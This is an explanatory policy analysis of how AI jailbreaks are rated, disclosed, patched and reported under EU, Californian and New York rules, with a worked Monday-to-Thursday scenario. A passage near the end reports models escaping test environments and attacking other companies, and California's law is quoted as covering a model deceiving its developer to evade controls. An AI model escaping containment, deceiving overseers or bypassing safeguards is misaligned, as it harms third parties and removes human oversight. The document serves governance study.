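A short pause can still be justified when nobody yet knows how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose a suspension causes 1 unit of harm a day and a serious jailbreak would cause 20. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 5 percent, or 10 percent if half the attackers would just move to another model. If one day of testing on rival models lowers that chance to 1 percent, restoring access then limits the harm from the suspension to 1 unit, whereas waiting 18 days raises it to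 18. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the lack of anyone both sides trusted to judge the severity quickly did more harm in June than the decision to suspend.

### How the severity scale works

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

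- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, however, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without scoring the other three axes.

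Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the assessor would have scored the other axes and reached a more serious level. The same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Its capability gain would score zero and its level would be CJS-0, even if the prompt were public and worked first time. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists another of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4.

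By Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings, the bypass that took Fable 5 offline would rate CJS-0. An official who thought it gave attackers even a little extra capability would have to score the other axes too, and by mid-June press coverage had made the technique about as discoverable as possible. The scale would therefore not have settled the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether the bypass gave attackers extra capability, which the two sides could have tested.

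The capability gain falls when a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, even though the release makes nobody safer. The same is true of the uplift in the example safety case.

### Turning levels into deadlines

The draft grades jailbreaks by severity but sets no deadline for fixing them at any level. Anthropic promises to begin mitigating the most severe class at once, but otherwise says only that it will use the scale to calibrate its response.

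A developer could use the scale to set patching deadlines. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the last, harm builds up steadily, and the developer wants to allow the same total harm at every level. If a CJS-1 jailbreak may stay open for 30 days, the limit is 6 days for CJS-2, about 29 hours for CJS-3 and just under 6 hours for CJS-4. Anthropic's 2025 tests suggest that it could retrain and evaluate a classifier within 6 hours, but deploying one could take days. A developer with a CJS-4 jailbreak would probably have to block a whole category of requests or withdraw the model while it finished the patch.

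No axis measures how long an attacker needs the model's help, although a jailbreak that supports a 2-day intrusion needs a faster fix than one at the same level that supports a 60-day project.

The clock in Anthropic's promise depends on confirmed severity. In June the company never accepted that the severity was high, so the clock would not have started. A stricter rule would assign a provisional severity level as soon as a report arrived and start the clock then.

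US federal agencies long had to repair software flaws by deadlines based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, the government replaced this rule with a decision framework because the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what systems it exposed. The CJS scale likewise does not distinguish between a jailbreak in a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak in a model that can operate a company's servers, where it is far more dangerous.

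### Who should do the grading

Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid start but doubts that companies should own a scale that rates their own models. It would prefer a body such as OWASP to own it, a non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepts Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor at most, but regards the scale as a bid to write rules for the whole industry.

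CNAS proposed a government-run alternative four days before the controls ended. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge how universal it is, how deep it goes, how dangerous the things it unlocks are and how widely it has spread. Depth means whether it works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out itself. The response would range from a patch, to limiting access to verified users, to a public shutdown. The developer would no longer do the grading, but the government was also a party to the dispute in June.

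The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its shared Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Its four scores run from 0 to 3 and measure nearly the same things. Two scores form a severity rating and two form a likelihood rating, and together they give a result from low to critical. The Forum stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that it should be handled through ordinary procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

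### Where an outside researcher can report a jailbreak

Most people who find a jailbreak cannot telephone senior officials as Amazon could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that many developers offer no official way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If the company usually handles such reports this way, a jailbreak can go unpatched indefinitely after someone reports it.

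Like Anthropic's bounty programme, OpenAI's programme for jailbreaks that concern weapons of mass destruction requires secrecy from participants even after a fix. Secrecy gives the developer time to repair the weakness before attackers learn of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the requirement has no end date and doesn't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and he reports that even with his organisation, developers dispute how severe a weakness is and set repair schedules on their own.

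The channel Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the suspension avoids several of these problems. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. However, the channel pays nothing, so a researcher who could sell a jailbreak has less reason to report it there. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, which should help it start work on reports sooner.

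Barton-Cooper and Gleave eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant authorities at the same time. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model's jailbreaks took to fix, a figure missing from Anthropic's account of the June incident. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's process, but developers can ignore the reports.

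## European and American rules on monitoring and incidents after release

A developer can ignore a report of a jailbreak unless a law requires it to act. The European Union's AI Act partly does so by requiring some companies to carry out post-market monitoring and report serious incidents to the authorities. California and New York have passed narrower laws. None of the three laws sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak, but they affect what a developer must show before release and what regulators learn afterwards.

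### Two sets of European duties

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive fields, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing, or as safety components of products such as medical devices. *Article 72* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. *Article 73* requires the provider to report serious incidents.

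Neither duty has much effect yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive fields and 2 August 2028 for products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy, gives 2 August 2026 as that article's starting date, so the two duties may formally have begun. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so providers have little to monitor until those sections apply.

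The duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk" matter more for the misuse of products like ChatGPT and Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of these models have had to do the following since 2 August 2025: test the models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the models against cyberattack. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year.

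For models released before August 2025, the duties begin on 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. These models include Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic first argued that it would fix jailbreaks fast enough, but not Claude Fable 5.

Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. ITPro reports that Google and OpenAI agreed to the Code and Meta refused. A developer that does not follow it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

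### What a developer must show before release

The Code addresses misuse in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before release, a developer must identify the systemic risks from its model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it.

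Developers set their own criteria for what is acceptable, but they must justify them and add a safety margin that allows for the chance that someone will get around the safeguards or that the safeguards will be switched off. The biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, did not run for eleven months.

The Code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. It does not define "sufficiently" or set a minimum number of hours that a filter must withstand attack or a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

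The more a developer's decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it. This could be demanding for a company that relies on bans and patches. If its case that misuse risk is low assumes that staff fix jailbreaks within ten days, it should have evidence that they can, such as a timed test using a jailbreak they weren't told about in advance.

The developer then explains its decision in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company that adopted Anthropic's 2025 forecast could write that its justification fails if public universal jailbreaks are available on more than one day in five, a condition that a regulator could check.

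The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on sale, but does not have to approve it first. It may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it, so on that timetable a full report could have arrived after the withdrawal.

### What monitoring has to find out

After release, the developer must gather information that could show that a risk has become unacceptable. The Code's examples of how to do this include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and records of users who break the rules. A developer must consider these methods but need not use all of them, so a developer that stores no conversations for some business customers could still comply.

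Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. A company normally cannot delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. This gives them more freedom to publish than the bounty hunters whose confidentiality agreements, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained, have no end date. But the company chooses the evaluators, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak may not benefit from these rules.

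If something materially undermines the justification for release, the developer must update its Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Six months is long compared with many misuse projects. In the hypothetical 60-day project, the attacker is delayed 3 days by each of six bans and finishes on day 78. He could complete two such projects in a row, taking 156 days, between scheduled updates. The AI Office would hear of him before the next update only if the developer recognised the six bans as a reason to doubt its safeguards, or if he caused a serious incident.

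### Jailbreaks, bans and near misses

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. The deadline for reporting it depends on the harm:

| Harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
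| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for "widespread" infringements. The provider must report before these limits expire if it has already established the link between its system and the harm.

A jailbreak that has harmed nobody does not fit this definition. The phrase "serious cybersecurity breach" seems to cover theft, unauthorised access and attacks carried out with the model, because the Code deals with theft and unauthorised access under security and with jailbreaks under safety. One could still argue that a jailbreak counts, since the user has defeated a protective measure. The contractors who used an access key to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its biological filters are a closer case, because they had no permission to use the model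 at all.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A universal jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify if someone with harmful intent had found it, but it is less clear whether it qualifies when only a paid tester has used it. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but they can require a developer to update its Model Report or reassess its procedures. The developer must also include data about near misses in the report on any serious incident to which they may be connected.

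A wave of bans, however large, is not in itself a serious incident. Whether a developer has to report anything depends on what the users did before they were banned. A developer that bans 5,000 accounts for copying its model's answers may have nothing to report, but if someone used just one banned account to break into a hospital's network, the developer may have five days to report it. If the Tumbler Ridge shooting had taken place in Europe, OpenAI's ban of the shooter eight months earlier would not have been reportable, because she had not yet hurt anyone.

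The reporting deadlines run from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. A developer that discovers an intrusion three months late still has the full five days to report it. The deadlines therefore don't push companies to detect incidents sooner, although detection is the slowest stage of many responses. The duty to monitor does, but it sets no time limit for detection.

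Incident reports under the European Code might still contain information that the public record lacks. A report must give the incident's start and end dates, or best estimates of them, and explain any failure or circumvention of the safeguards. Anthropic has never published the date of the first harmful use in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If the group had breached a European organisation and Anthropic had known this on the day of detection, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have passed halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. Anthropic would then have had to give the AI Office an estimate of that first date. Outsiders might not have seen the estimate, because the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what developers submit.

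Article 73 could complicate quick repairs to high-risk systems. A provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. On a narrow reading, this covers only changes made in order to investigate, and the provider remains free to patch. A cautious company could avoid the question by keeping a copy of the old filter and its logs, then sending a short first report, which the article allows to be incomplete, before it deploys the new filter.

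The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in its *EU AI Act* that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an "early warning system" for harmful patterns, and Latham & Watkins took the draft's examples as a sign that the Commission wants broad reporting. The aim of early warning is a reason to include near misses. But the draft covers only high-risk systems, and guidance cannot change the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm.

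### What the Commission has done with its powers

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In extreme cases it can also have a model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This power resembles the one the US government exercised over Fable 5 in June through export controls, but it is part of a permanent system of supervision.

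The Commission has few people to do this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, might soon cover hundreds of models.

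The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one group of requests, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other group to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

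It is also unclear how strongly these letters bind the companies. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Commission's procedure for AI systems, as Mondaq describes it, a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. The recipients mentioned by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did reply, and the AI Office was analysing their answers in early November.

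On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that both companies report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. It wants to know how many incidents there were and which took place in Europe. She adds that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

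These incidents involved models acting on their own during tests, so they reveal little about how the Commission would treat a user who gets past a filter. They do show a weakness in any system that relies on companies to report incidents. A developer cannot report what it has not noticed, and the Commission had no independent way to count unreported incidents. It is building its own test environments, which would help it measure how easily a model can be jailbroken, but not how quickly the developer notices real abuse.

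### Narrower duties in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

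Four kinds of incident count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

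California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, so the law includes a version of uplift. A European developer, by contrast, has to report harm to which its model contributed even if a search engine would have been just as useful to the attacker.

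New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they use outside assessors, and follow it. The law does not require an independent audit. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that promised in its framework to fix serious jailbreaks within ten days but regularly took forty could be penalized. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's current policy does not specify a number of days, so a regulator has no such deadline to enforce.

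How much Illinois's SB 315 or any other law on incidents and audits adds would depend on whether developers must report incidents that caused no harm. It would also depend on whether auditors may test a company's response, for example with a staged attack, or only read the company's description of it.

### A jailbreak found on Monday and patched on Thursday

Suppose that on a Monday morning an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak that works on questions about biology and hacking. The developer confirms it that afternoon and deploys a new classifier on Thursday. The next table compares what the developer would have to report in three versions of this scenario, as if New York's law were already in force.

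| Rules | Nobody is known to have misused it | A thief used it on Tuesday to steal a company's data | A user's attack killed one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU Code | No incident report, perhaps an updated Model Report | Report within 5 days of learning of the model's role | Report within 10 days of learning of the model's role |
| Article 73 | Nothing | Report within 15 days if a high-risk system was involved and the harm is serious enough | Report within 10 days if a high-risk system was involved |
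| California | Nothing | Nothing, unless it became a catastrophe | Nothing, unless it was part of a catastrophe |
| New York | Probably nothing | Probably the same as California | Probably the same as California |

The last column shows how narrow the California law is. If a jailbroken model follows a murderer's instructions and one person dies, the death falls outside all four categories on a literal reading, because the model has not escaped its developer's control and nobody has stolen its weights. The European and Californian rules therefore differ far more in what a company must report than in how quickly it must report it.

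The table would be the same if the developer had taken a month to patch the jailbreak, with the same reports due by the same dates. But a slower patch could give someone time to misuse the jailbreak, which would change which column applies.

In the first column, whether the developer has to update its European Model Report depends on what it claimed there. If it wrote that it expected occasional jailbreaks and would close each one within ten days, a jailbreak that stayed open for three days after it was reported, and perhaps a few days before, would be consistent with that. If it claimed that no universal jailbreak would get past its filters, a single one would undermine the justification. The Code thus gives developers an incentive to admit in advance that some jailbreaks will succeed, which is also more accurate.

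In the thief's case, if the police tell the developer about the theft on the following Monday, the developer's five-day deadline to report it falls on Saturday, eleven days after the theft and nine days after the patch. The report cannot help that victim, but it could help others if the AI Office warned companies whose models had the same weakness. The Code does not require the Office to do this.

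If a patch or other deliberate change to a model requires a new Model Report, the developer must complete the report and the underlying risk assessment before putting the change on the market. Retraining the model might require a new report if it materially altered what the model could do, but adding a classifier that only blocks more requests should not. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to update its filters before retraining the model.

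### Whether a fast response can justify a release

California's SB 53 sets no limit on the risk a developer may accept. The developer decides what is acceptable, publishes its reasoning and must then follow it, so it can rely on account bans and patches if it describes them truthfully. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act omits that prohibition.

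The European rules require the risk to be acceptable, and people could read this requirement in two ways. On the first reading, a fast response can help make the risk acceptable. The requirement applies to the risk of harm, not the number of jailbreaks, and the developer has to estimate how probable the harm is. If an attacker needs 60 days and the developer reliably and permanently stops him within ten, the probability falls just as it would with a stronger filter. The Code's list of safeguards is open-ended, and includes monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and widening access gradually as monitoring shows how people use the model. A recital, which helps to interpret the Code, adds that regulators should recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

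On the second reading, a fast response is an extra duty for developers whose safeguards already work. The Code places monitoring after release under risk analysis, as a way to check whether the earlier decision still holds. A separate commitment covers safeguards and specifically requires robustness against jailbreaks. Its examples include neither account bans nor patches. Before proceeding, the developer must also ensure that the risks "are and will remain acceptable", which is hard to promise if it relies on patching weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The features that the Code says make a risk systemic include harm that happens too fast for safeguards to keep up and harm that nobody can reverse.

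The text best supports a reading between these two. A developer may count its response when it estimates the risk, provided it has tested that response, but it cannot use a fast response to excuse a filter that fails at once. "Sufficiently robust" would mean little if it covered a filter that any novice could defeat in ten minutes. But "sufficiently" has to be measured against something, and it is sensible to compare the time an attacker needs with the time the developer takes to respond. Anthropic's abandoned 2025 standard worked in much this way, since quicker fixes lowered the score its filters had to reach.

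On this reading, a tested ten-day response could support releasing a model whose main danger was a 60-day laboratory project, but not one that could complete a network intrusion in two days.

By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor a court had publicly ruled on the point. The Commission had asked companies how they monitor their models but had not said what answer would satisfy it. Virkkunen's closest remark to an answer, in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, was that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. She was responding to industry warnings about human extinction and did not say whether safeguards could make a dangerous model acceptable.

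The EU has explicitly rejected relying on cleanup afterwards for AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate such images, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Removing such content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", Virkkunen said, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. The harm is complete within seconds of a single request, so no account ban or patch could come in time. Her reasoning would also apply to other harms that need only one answer from an AI system, but less easily to a project that needs months of help.

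Before the Commission decides, a developer can put its tested response times in its Model Report and see whether the AI Office objects.
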